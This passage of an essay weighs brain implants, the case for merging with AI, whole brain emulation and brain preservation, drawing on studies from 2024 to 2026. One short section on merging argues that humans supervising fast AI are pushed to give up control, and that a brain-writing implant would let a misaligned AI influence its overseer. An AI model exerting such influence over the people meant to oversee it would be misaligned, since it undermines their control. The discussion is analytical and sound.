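| Neuralink's target for its speech trial | 140 | 11.7 |
| Comfortable spoken narration | 160 | 13.3 |

Based on the figures in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink's users will speak slightly more slowly than a narrator if the company hits its target.

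### The argument for merging

Musk's case for keeping pace with AI needs four premises:

1. People fall behind machines because they exchange information with them too slowly.
2. A wider channel would make a person and a machine together far more capable.
3. The human part would still steer.
4. The devices would arrive in time.

Zheng and Meister estimate how fast people choose between possible actions, ignoring variations that don't affect the result, such as how hard a typist strikes a key. An expert typist produces about 10 bits per second. To check whether the fingers were the bottleneck, they looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record-holder took in the arrangement in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per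 second. Memory champions take in about 5 bits per second from binary digits and 18 from packs of cards. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead.

Ten bits per second is a loose average. The same survey lists speech at 39 bits per second, reading at up to 45 and object recognition at up to 50. Even 50 falls far short of the gains of several orders of magnitude that the merger argument depends on. After Neuralink's second operation, Musk predicted that its users would beat the existing record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come".

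Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Counting them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones where people hope to keep up with AI.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics, which promotes fast implants, accepts that decisions are slow. But Angle argues that reading a slow decision out of a noisy brain still takes a detailed recording, much as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to capture a short number plate. Angle also argues that experience is richer than decisions. In a game where a player throws a ball left for a cat and right for a dog, each decision carries one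 bit, but a player who could only tell a robot "left" would miss the fun. Both points are good reasons to build better implants, but neither offers a way to think faster.

Jiang raises the best remaining doubt, which is that all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies and so cannot rule out a faster internal stream of plans that never reaches the mouth or hands. An implant user who reliably exceeded 50 bits per second on a task requiring meaningful choices would be strong evidence for such a stream, but nobody has come close.

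The BrainGate team found that decoding quality rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 electrodes would add about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

Communication is also only part of any job. If someone spends a quarter of the working day putting words into a computer, an instantaneous channel would make that person at most a third faster. The saving is smaller still for people who delegate work to AI agents, because describing an eight-hour task in 100 words takes about 38 seconds at a comfortable speaking pace. Their time goes on deciding what to ask for and checking the results, and a faster output channel does little for either.

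A channel into the brain might do more if it could deliver skills and knowledge directly. Jiang doubts this would work for physical skills. A pianist's ability depends on their particular hands, muscles and hearing, and on years of correcting mistakes, so a pattern of activity copied from one pianist's cortex would not fit another person's body. Stimulation may speed up practice but probably can't replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract concepts into the brain, and none has done so.

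Neuralink's engineers recently spent three days building prototypes at the home of a man who had lost his speech. Tesla Mag reported that with one of them, he thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an AI agent called Grok carries it out on its own on his computer. This is valuable to him because he cannot speak, but a healthy person can do the same by talking to a phone.

Once the machine can act alone, the biological part can still contribute goals, knowledge only the person has, and a veto. None of these needs much bandwidth, since a veto is a single bit, but supervising every step does. Zheng and Meister note that when AI systems play the strategy game StarCraft against people, organisers slow them to a rate of actions that humans can sustain. If a machine made choices at 1,000 bits per second and its human half at 10, the human could approve about one choice in a hundred. A merged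 person who insisted on approving every choice would lose to a competitor who didn't, so merging leaves people under the same pressure to hand over control.

Whether people can steer a machine depends mainly on whether it does what they want. If it does, a telephone is enough to direct it. A faster connection won't make a misaligned machine obey, and one that writes into the brain would give it a new way to influence the person supposed to be in charge.

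The most promising reply is that an implant could show an AI what people want more fully than words can. Jiang describes a high-bandwidth implant as a probe that might detect error signals, fatigue, emotions and half-formed intentions. An AI that detected its user's unease before the user expressed it might stop sooner. But the recording would also include impulses the user was suppressing and words the user had considered and rejected. Jiang argues that a decoded state counts as someone's expression only once they have selected and confirmed it, which brings back the slow human step.

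Neuralink has permission to start LINK, the first "pivotal" US trial of an implanted brain interface. A pivotal trial gathers the evidence a company needs to seek approval for sale. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has not announced how many people will take part or when the trial will end, and that success would not guarantee approval. Merge Labs says it is thinking "in decades rather than years". By contrast, the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling every few months.

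The argument for merging with machines to keep up with AI works only if good interfaces arrive before superintelligence. A superintelligent AI might design much better interfaces, which may make Kurzweil's date of around 2045 for the merger look less far-fetched, but by then the AI would already be ahead and people would depend on it to catch up.

### Restoring abilities and enhancing healthy people

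For someone who can neither move nor speak, even 20 words per minute is a huge gain, and the trials are good evidence that implants can achieve it. It is less clear how many people need an implant. Zheng and Meister point out that most paralysed people can hear and speak, and could dictate text or give an exoskeleton a few spoken commands. Angle replies that people want to control their own movements, and that nobody who can move would permanently hand control of their body to an AI copilot. That seems a fair reason to offer patients the choice, provided they know the surgical risks.

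Healthy people have much less to gain from brain implants. The best Neuralink users have roughly matched the speed of a mouse, which requires no surgery. Interfaces without implants avoid the risk but are far slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, the non-implanted device reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second and the mouse about 5 to 6. Evidence on the safety of implants is also limited. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found that studies had small, sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up, and warns against treating any design as generally safe.

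Neuralink plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. Altman has said that he would not have anything implanted in his own head, according to the same report. Success with patients does not make it likely that healthy people will benefit, because an implant helps patients by bypassing damage that healthy people do not have, between the brain and the muscles.

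### Why merging does not make anyone immortal

Someone with an implant still has a brain that ages and dies. Angle suggests, partly in jest, that today's data rates are enough for people to abandon their bodies and act through robots, but they would still need their brains.

Neuralink's brain implant does not store a copy of the person. It has 1,024 electrodes, while a human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, or about 100 million per electrode. Memories are probably stored mostly in the strengths of some 100 trillion synapses, which the electrodes do not measure. Years of recordings from the motor cortex would show how someone tried to move a cursor but very little about their childhood memories.

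Merging people with machines could lead to digital immortality only if artificial parts took over the work of the brain's own cells as they failed. Philosophers use the idea of replacing neurons one by one to test theories of consciousness and identity, but today's brain-computer interfaces don't replace neurons. They rely on signals from living neurons and lose those signals when the neurons die.

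## Emulating a human brain

Anyone who hopes to outlive their brain needs a replacement that can do everything the brain does, which no implant can. Whole brain emulation is the most detailed proposal for one. A 2008 technical roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the field its distinction between simulating a brain and emulating one. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that researchers had become far better at recording brains, mapping them and running models of them, but still didn't know how much biological detail an emulation needs.

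### From a living brain to a running model

The work starts with a living brain, because a dead one has no activity to record. Electrodes time each spike to the millisecond but reach only a few hundred to a few thousand neurons. In calcium imaging, researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film them. This has covered about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but usually at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to separate the individual spikes of many neurons. Proteins that respond to voltage are faster and have worked for tens of thousands of neurons in young zebrafish, though only briefly. Modellers use some of the recorded activity to set the model's parameters and hold back the rest to test it.

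According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons, but they sample too slowly to capture individual spikes. Mammals are much harder to record because light doesn't reach neurons deep inside a large brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

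Technicians map the wiring after death. They photograph every slice of the fixed brain with an electron microscope, at about 10 nanometres per pixel. The pictures show the outlines of cells and the synapses where neurons pass signals to one another, but very little of the chemistry. Expansion microscopy can show more of the chemistry. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, and it swells to as much as twenty times its normal size. Synapses are then visible under an ordinary light microscope, and fluorescent dyes can show which proteins they contain.

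To make a connectome, a map of neurons and synapses, software traces each neuron through the stack of images. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the project lead of the 2025 review, gives the time for this as 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human labour on the newest fly map at the equivalent of 44 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour for each of its 166,000 neurons, which fits Schons's figure.

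Tracing has become much cheaper. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. Mammals cost more because their neurons are larger and branch more. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and that proofreading it would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released an AI tracing tool, PATHFINDER, that reduces human proofreading about eightyfold. Based on Wellcome's figures, that would cut the proofreading cost to between $90 million and $260 million. Schons now expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions.

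The next step turns the map into something that runs. A common digital neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which reduces a cell to a single voltage V:

τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + input from other neurons

The voltage leaks back towards its resting value, V_rest, at a speed that depends on τ (tau), while incoming spikes push it up or down. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. In the simplest models based on a connectome, the push from one neuron to another is the number of synapses between them times a constant, which is positive if the sending cell excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. More detailed models follow the flow of ions through separate parts of each cell and can have millions of parameters per neuron.

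Finally, modellers run the network and connect it to a virtual or robotic body. They can then compare both its activity and its behaviour with the animal's.

### What the wiring leaves out

Suppose one synapse raises a neuron's voltage by 0.3 millivolts, and the neuron fires at 7 millivolts above rest. Twenty-four synapses acting together add 7.2 millivolts and make it fire. If each synapse adds only 0.2 millivolts, the same 24 add 4.8 and it doesn't fire. The wiring is the same in both cases, but the receptors and ion channels differ, and electron microscopes mostly don't show them.

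The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. More recently, researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the routes the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The worm makes over 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides, and some can trigger responses within seconds.

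Critics often ask why there is still no working emulation of an animal as simple as this worm. Schons answers that worms are unusually hard to record. The worm's head is 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice its width every second, while the body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. This explains well why the recordings are missing. But researchers have had the worm's wiring for forty years, and the wiring alone has not been enough to produce an emulation.

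One way round the shortage of recordings is to study small animals and learn rules that predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules. Modellers could then apply the rules to brains too large to record. Learning the rules requires data on activity and wiring from the same animal, which very few projects have collected. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in one young zebrafish and then scanned its brain, at a cost of more than $10 million since 2019. Schons calls the approach speculative, and it could fail if the scans leave out a detail that matters. Details that might matter include hormones, the electrical junctions between some neurons, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can show which of these an emulation needs, and they want to start with worms, fish and flies.

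Learning is even harder to emulate. Synapses grow stronger or weaker over seconds to hours, and neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days and weeks. Most brain models leave this out and keep every connection at the strength inferred from the scan. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could never form a lasting memory. A person who survived this way would be much like a patient with profound amnesia.

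The missing learning rules are difficult to measure. The methods that map every synapse in detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can map the same brain before and after it learns something. Approximate rules may not be good enough. Some common sedatives impair memory just by changing how one type of receptor responds, so an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might start out as a good copy and then drift away from the original.

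### From worm to human

The table draws on the figures of Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Best recording of single neurons | Wiring map | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About half the neurons | About ten complete maps | Crawl realistically and respond to simple sensations |
| Young zebrafish | Roughly 100,000 | About 80% of the brain, too slowly for spikes | Whole brain scanned, proofreading under way | Reproduce some eye and swimming responses |
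| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands | Complete | Predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Imitate a patch of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny samples from patients | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Run at full scale with guessed wiring |

The human wiring map is even thinner than the percentage suggests, since people have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

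In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, which was too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The program ran at 1/120th of natural speed. It showed that a computer can hold a network of that size. Under the 2008 roadmap's definitions, it was a simulation rather than an emulation, because nobody had measured the connections it was supposed to reproduce.

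Brain activity is difficult to predict even in animals with small brains. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could forecast the worms' brain activity only about 20 seconds ahead. The networks learned from past activity without modelling the biology, so they weren't emulations, but their accuracy is a benchmark for emulations to beat.

### The "uploaded" fruit fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards slices of banana, stopped to clean itself and then ate, with a flickering brain shown beside it. Its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) called it a real uploaded animal and claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but did not explain what the percentage measured.

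Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) set out how the system works. It repeats four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons in the brain model, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model, about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with 50 million connections from a real fly's connectome, runs for 15 milliseconds.
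3. Software reads a handful of output neurons. Two control steering, one controls forward speed, and others trigger feeding or grooming.
4. A virtual body with 87 joints carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

More than 1,000 neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Eon Systems selected a few of them and set by hand how strongly each affected movement. The commands went to controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. In a living fly, the nerve cord (the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord) turns such commands into leg movements, but the connectome Eon used covers only the brain. The model could not learn, and Eon described the activity of its visual system as somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did.

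The brain model therefore contributed very little to what viewers saw. A short script telling the body to groom when dusty, eat when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation wants brain emulation to succeed, but its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body this capable hides the brain's mistakes. The controllers turn even a noisy or badly timed signal from the brain model into a neat step.

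Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, tested a related worry by connecting a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. After training, the worm's network could make the fly walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A convincing walk therefore doesn't show that the right brain is controlling the body. Brunton's experiment isn't an exact test of Eon's fly, because her team trained the link between brain and legs with reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), while Eon says it set its links by hand. But Eon's virtual body could walk with no brain attached, so its video is even weaker evidence.

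Some of the criticism came from people close to the company. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, built the brain model and co-wrote the 2025 review. He told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

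Eon's chief executive told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. Models do vary in how many neurons, cell types and forms of learning they include, and Zanichelli and colleagues score them on ten such scales. But if a simplified network with real wiring counts as a partial upload, then Shiu's 2024 model already was one before Eon gave it a body. The word would also no longer indicate whether the individual was preserved, which is what people most want to know. A better test, which nobody has done, would be to teach a living fly something difficult, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation retains what the fly learned.

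The 2024 model is the more impressive result. Shiu's team fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, and the activity that spread through the network matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Very simple neurons with the right wiring were enough to produce this match. Schons adds that most of the virtual brain was kept silent so that it would not interfere.

Later in 2026, researchers filled one of Eon's gaps with a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). It is the largest brain map so far, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Within days, programmers were using the map to play Doom and Super Mario 64 (Gil, 2026, *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain*). Ferreira (2026), in *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet*, also reported parallel parking and bitcoin trading. Flies did not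 evolve to do any of this, so, as in the sphinx problem, whatever skill the programs showed probably came from how people connected the neurons to the controls.

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by about March 2028, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds the largest public effort, aims to have scanned about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and hopes to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. Unless Eon is far ahead of everyone else, a 2028 emulation would have to rely mostly on estimated wiring.

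### Scaling up to a person

A human brain has about 610,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The recording row below is calculated at 200 measurements per neuron per second, and the tracing row at today's tracing price for small animals.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Measurements per second to record them all | 28 million | 14 billion | 17.2 trillion |
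| Tracing at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Graphics processors to run simple neurons | 1 | About 20 | About 20,000 |

Today's best optical recordings measure a million cells about 20 times a second. Those 20 million measurements per second are nearly enough for a fly brain but only about a millionth of what a human brain would need. Schons calculates that the cost of tracing would have to fall to $10 per neuron to produce a mouse connectome for a billion dollars, and to one cent per neuron to produce a human one for the same amount.

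Images of a whole mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill about an exabyte, which is a million terabytes, and a human brain would fill 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. The best compression shrinks such images by a factor of up to 128, leaving around 16 to 22 exabytes for one person.

Processors are the smallest obstacle. Schons estimates that emulating a mouse brain takes 5 to 10 quadrillion operations per second, while the 2025 review estimates about 0.1 quadrillion. The gap matters less than it seems because both agree that a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and that moving data is the tighter limit. A human model would need 1 to 3 petabytes. The largest single chip in the 2025 review holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the model alone would take about 3,500 to 10,400 chips. Renting 20,000 processors at about $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million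 a year.

Andregg promises uploads that run faster than real time and keep up with AI, arguing that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. But the processors running an upload have to exchange signals about every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At ten times natural speed, they would have 10 microseconds for each step. A 2026 calculation for a fairly detailed neuron model found that the arithmetic alone would take about 11 microseconds, but that five times natural speed was plausible. Future hardware could improve on that, though communication can also take a lot of time, as it did in the Fudan simulation, which ran at 1/120th of natural speed.

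### Costs and dates

Schons thinks researchers could build a well-validated emulation of a fly-sized brain in three to eight years, for around $100 million. If they succeed, he puts the first convincing mouse emulation at about $1 billion in the 2030s and the first human one at tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 years for the human.

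Human emulation might therefore arrive as early as the late 2040s or as late as the 2090s. Someone who was 40 in 2026 would be in their early sixties in the late 2040s and over 110 by the end of the 2090s. For most adults alive now, whether emulation arrives in time depends on which end of Schons's range is right, or on whether their brains can be stored until then.

Schons's budget also assumes that prices keep falling. He estimates that at current prices for microscopes and storage, the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, more than he expects the whole emulation to cost.

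The first human emulation will probably be a generic brain rather than a copy of a particular person. Schons expects modellers to combine data from many brains to get enough coverage, so the model would not have any one person's memories. He treats the transfer of an individual as a further, more speculative step. The generic model would help with that step, because the rules for how each type of neuron behaves and learns may be much the same in everyone. Researchers might work out those rules once and then need only data on a person's wiring and molecules.

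### What more capable AI could speed up

AI already does much of the tracing. It could also compress images, choose the most informative experiments, write faster simulation software and search for rules that predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. If AI research speeds up as some expect, these parts of the work might take months instead of decades.

The other parts happen in laboratories, where technicians have to fix, swell, stain and photograph tissue, and the chemistry can't be hurried. Schons doubts that large gains in a few steps would lead to similar gains in the whole process, because it has dozens of steps that depend on one another and much of the skill comes from years of hands-on training. His dates already allow for some help from AI.

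The 2026 calculation that put a limit on running speed also includes an estimate of the shortest possible route to a human emulation once AI has surpassed people. A human brain fills about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. With the best current expansion method, one microscope images about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so it would need about 900,000 years. Other microscopes are 56 times faster but too coarse to trace every neuron. If engineers combined that speed with the sharpness of the expansion method, 16,000 microscopes could finish in a year. Each cubic millimetre would also need 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling, which is a year of full-time work for 900 to 1,500 people or an equivalent number of robots.

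More microscopes would shorten the scan, but two other stages must come first. Researchers must learn how neurons change over time, partly by growing them in dishes, where they take one to three months to mature. Then they must test the whole process on at least one mouse. The estimate is about six months if everything works the first time and more than a year if it doesn't. These numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because an AI model did much of the detailed estimation and the faster microscope doesn't exist yet.

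A year may be too short. Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to work out the rules by which a brain learns. A million would cost about $100 million, while 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Checking the result also takes time that AI can't shorten. An emulated mouse could perhaps live through a year in a few months, but to find out whether it aged and remembered like a real mouse, researchers would have to wait a year for the real one. A careful team might also insist on emulating a monkey before a person.

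Optimists reply that brains must be robust, since people go on thinking and talking after losing quite large amounts of tissue. If so, crude models of neurons might be good enough, and a team could build a usable emulation long before it understood every molecule. This is plausible if the models' errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out. It's less plausible if an error affects every synapse in the same way, as a tiny dose of LSD does.

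Another hope is that a superintelligent AI would find a way to scan living brains without slicing them. Functional MRI now resolves details about a tenth of a millimetre across, thousands of times too coarse to show a synapse, and the sharpest optical methods reach only about a millimetre deep. Any new method would have to get petabytes of information out of a working brain without overheating it. No known method comes close, though a superintelligence might know more physics and engineering than humans do now.

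Unless such a method turns up, a team that found it had stained for the wrong proteins could not stain again for the right ones, because the brain would be gone. This makes it very hard to skip the long practice on animals, however good the AI is.

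## Preserving brains and building copies from personal records

If human emulation arrives at the slow end of Schons's range, nearly every adult alive today will die before anyone can use it. People who still want to be included can arrange now for an organisation to preserve their brain at death, in the hope that someone will later be able to scan and run it. They can also leave enough messages, recordings and interviews for a program to imitate them.

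### Vitrification, fixation and the two together

Freezing a brain forms ice in the tissue, which breaks many of the connections between neurons. In vitrification, technicians avoid the ice by pumping cryoprotectants, chemicals that work like antifreeze, through the blood vessels and then cooling the brain until it sets like glass. Nothing moves in this state, and in principle the cells could work again after rewarming. But cryoprotectants are toxic at high doses, and they enter the brain from the blood much more slowly than water leaves it, so the brain shrivels as they go in.

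*Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026) went further than any earlier work. The researchers cooled slices of mouse hippocampus, a region that forms memories, to −196 °C and kept them glassy for up to a week. After rewarming, the neurons fired and passed signals to one another. Their synapses also grew stronger after intense stimulation, which is the standard laboratory model of learning. The strengthened signals reached 138% of their starting level, against 158% in untreated slices. The difference was not statistically significant, but with seven slices in one group and eight in the other, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

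The team then vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull. Gradually raising the dose of the vitrifying solution shrank the brain to less than half its normal weight, and it never responded again. Alternating the full-strength solution with a rehydrating one kept the weight at about 70%, and slices cut from these brains worked, though only one attempt in three was usable. The slices last 10 to 15 hours at most, so longer-term recovery is unknown. No mouse woke up, and the team did not test whether memories survived. German and colleagues warn that their cooling and warming method is close to its size limit, and a human brain is about 3,000 times as heavy as a mouse's.

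Shrinkage is still the main problem in larger brains. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, an abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, describes rabbit brains that were vitrified without visible ice damage but shrank enough to obscure their anatomy. Diluting the chemicals restored normal cell shapes in small samples of human cortex. Those samples came from one 73-year-old cancer patient who had been short of oxygen for two days before death, followed by a three-hour delay after it. These conditions make the test realistic, but it involved only one person.

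Aldehyde fixation is much older and more reliable. Formaldehyde and similar chemicals link proteins together, which locks the tissue in place. Neuroscientists routinely use fixation to prepare brains for microscopy. However, fixed tissue is dead, and nobody knows how to undo the links. Fixed brains can sit in fluid for decades, although some molecules gradually become harder to detect, as Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*.

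Aurelia Song, who founded the preservation company Nectome, combined the two methods. Fixing the brain first leaves time to add the cryoprotectants slowly, without crushing the cells. Song published this method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in 2015.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitrification | Structure, and possibly living function | Much of the brain's water, which distorts the cells | Slices from mouse brains work for hours after rewarming |
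| Aldehyde fixation | Cell shapes, synapses and most proteins | Electrical activity, chemical gradients and any known way to revive the tissue | Routine in laboratories |
| Fixation, then cryoprotectants and cold | The same as fixation, probably for much longer | The same as fixation | Traceable synapses in samples from rabbit and pig brains |

The evidence for the combined method is unusually good for this field. Kenneth Hayworth's Brain Preservation Foundation offered $100,000 for a brain whose synapses researchers could trace back to their neurons and that would probably last a century. Song's *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* describes how Hayworth watched her work for three days, sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers and imaged them himself. He and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung then traced neurons through the images. The rabbit brain won in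 2016 and the pig brain in 2018. The judges could examine only samples, since nobody can image a whole brain that size in such detail. Song had also started the pumps while the animals were unconscious but still alive, which the law does not allow with people.

### The minutes after death

Once the heart stops, enzymes start to break neurons down. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), most of the practitioners surveyed thought that the connections in a promptly cooled brain would stay traceable for between a few hours and a few days. The blood vessels are a more urgent problem because they stop letting fluid through much sooner, and the fixative then can't reach the tissue.

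Nectome's 2026 experiments on pigs measured how much sooner. Its team adapted Song's method to people who choose an assisted death:

1. The patient takes a blood thinner, so that clots don't block the vessels, and then the lethal medication.
2. After a doctor declares death, surgeons put a tube into the heart and wash out the blood.
3. They pump in aldehydes, followed by cryoprotectants.
4. They cool the brain to about −32 °C.

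The team used pigs as stand-ins for human patients. The cells were clearly damaged when the washout began about 18 minutes after the heart stopped. When it began just under 14 minutes after, the team found excellent preservation of neurons and synapses in samples from the brain's outer layer, according to the New Scientist report reposted in Clark's *Huge leap for brain preservation* (2026). The team's abstract, in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, gives a limit of about 14 minutes for starting the washout. Song uses a limit of 12 minutes, which she worked out in rats. Nectome's fastest surgery on a pig took four and a half minutes, so a prepared team has some margin.

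Nobody has yet matched this in a human. Song's best human brain came from a 46-year-old man with ALS, and she started pumping fluid into it 90 minutes after his death. Some regions received no fluid, and Hayworth judged that even a well-supplied region was not traceable. Song had hoped for a two-hour window, which would have let her work with ordinary hospices, but she gave up that plan when she saw the images. Longer delays are worse. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, a 2026 case report, describes a woman whose brain was removed 20 hours after her death. Some synapses were still visible, but the tissue was full of holes.

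Higher pumping pressure might rescue some late cases. *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which pressures up to about 150 mmHg improved the tissue, while 300 mmHg stretched the vessels and damaged the blood–brain barrier. It's unclear what such pressures do to synapses.

Visual inspection and scans can also miss cell damage in a preserved brain. In *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion*, Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues (2026) treated three human brains and a dog's with a fixative that also drew water out of the tissue. The brains looked adequate or good to the eye and on scans, but electron microscopy showed shrunken cells and distorted membranes.

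Storage is probably the easier part, though the longest claims rest on calculation. Nectome's team estimates that at −35 °C key molecular structures might degrade by as little as 0.1% in about 6,000 years, according to Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026). Song also tested one rat brain in front of Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, keeping half of it cold and the other half in an oven at 60 °C for 12 hours. Critch picked slices at random, had a university laboratory image them, and found the two halves nearly identical. He then recommended a $550,000 investment. Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives the rule of thumb that chemical reactions slow by half with every 10 °C of cooling. By that rule, 12 hours at 60 °C is equivalent to about a year at −35 °C, far short of 6,000 years, though some reactions slow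 more steeply.

The option with the best evidence is open only to terminally ill people who live in or can travel to a place where assisted dying is legal, and who die with a trained team present. Nectome is preparing to invite such people to Oregon. Anyone who dies suddenly, or alone at night, will almost certainly be reached too late for it.

### Does a preserved brain still hold the memories?

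Preserving a brain is useful only if it still contains what the person knew after its activity stops. The key assumption is that long-term memory is stored mainly in lasting connections between neurons and in the strengths of their synapses. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* and found that the vast majority of studies supported a role for synapses, but that the question was not settled.

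Some of the best evidence that memories don't need continuous brain activity comes from surgery. In certain operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain is electrically silent, and the patients keep their memories. In the cold, however, the tiny spines that carry many synapses disappear from mature hippocampal neurons. They grow back in the same places on warming, so something other than the spines must mark their locations.

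Fixation might preserve memories despite this kind of complication, because it keeps much more than the wiring. Nectome's *why do i believe preserving structure is enough* estimates that a single synapse contains about two million proteins and that almost all of them are probably still there after fixation. If memory depends on those molecules too, a fixed brain may still contain it, and the remaining problem would be scanning it. Preservation would fail if memories depended on something that stops or drains away at death, such as ongoing activity or chemical gradients.

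Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* They found that 70.5% agreed that memories lie primarily in connections and synaptic strengths. When asked whether someone could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, even one that included its individual molecules, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. The median estimate of the chance that a brain preserved by Song's method would retain enough information to decode at least some memories was 41%, but few respondents gave estimates near the median because answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

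The response rates were 12.1% among memory specialists and 7.3% among the rest, so people already interested in the subject may be overrepresented. The payments of $75 and $20 may have slightly reduced this bias.

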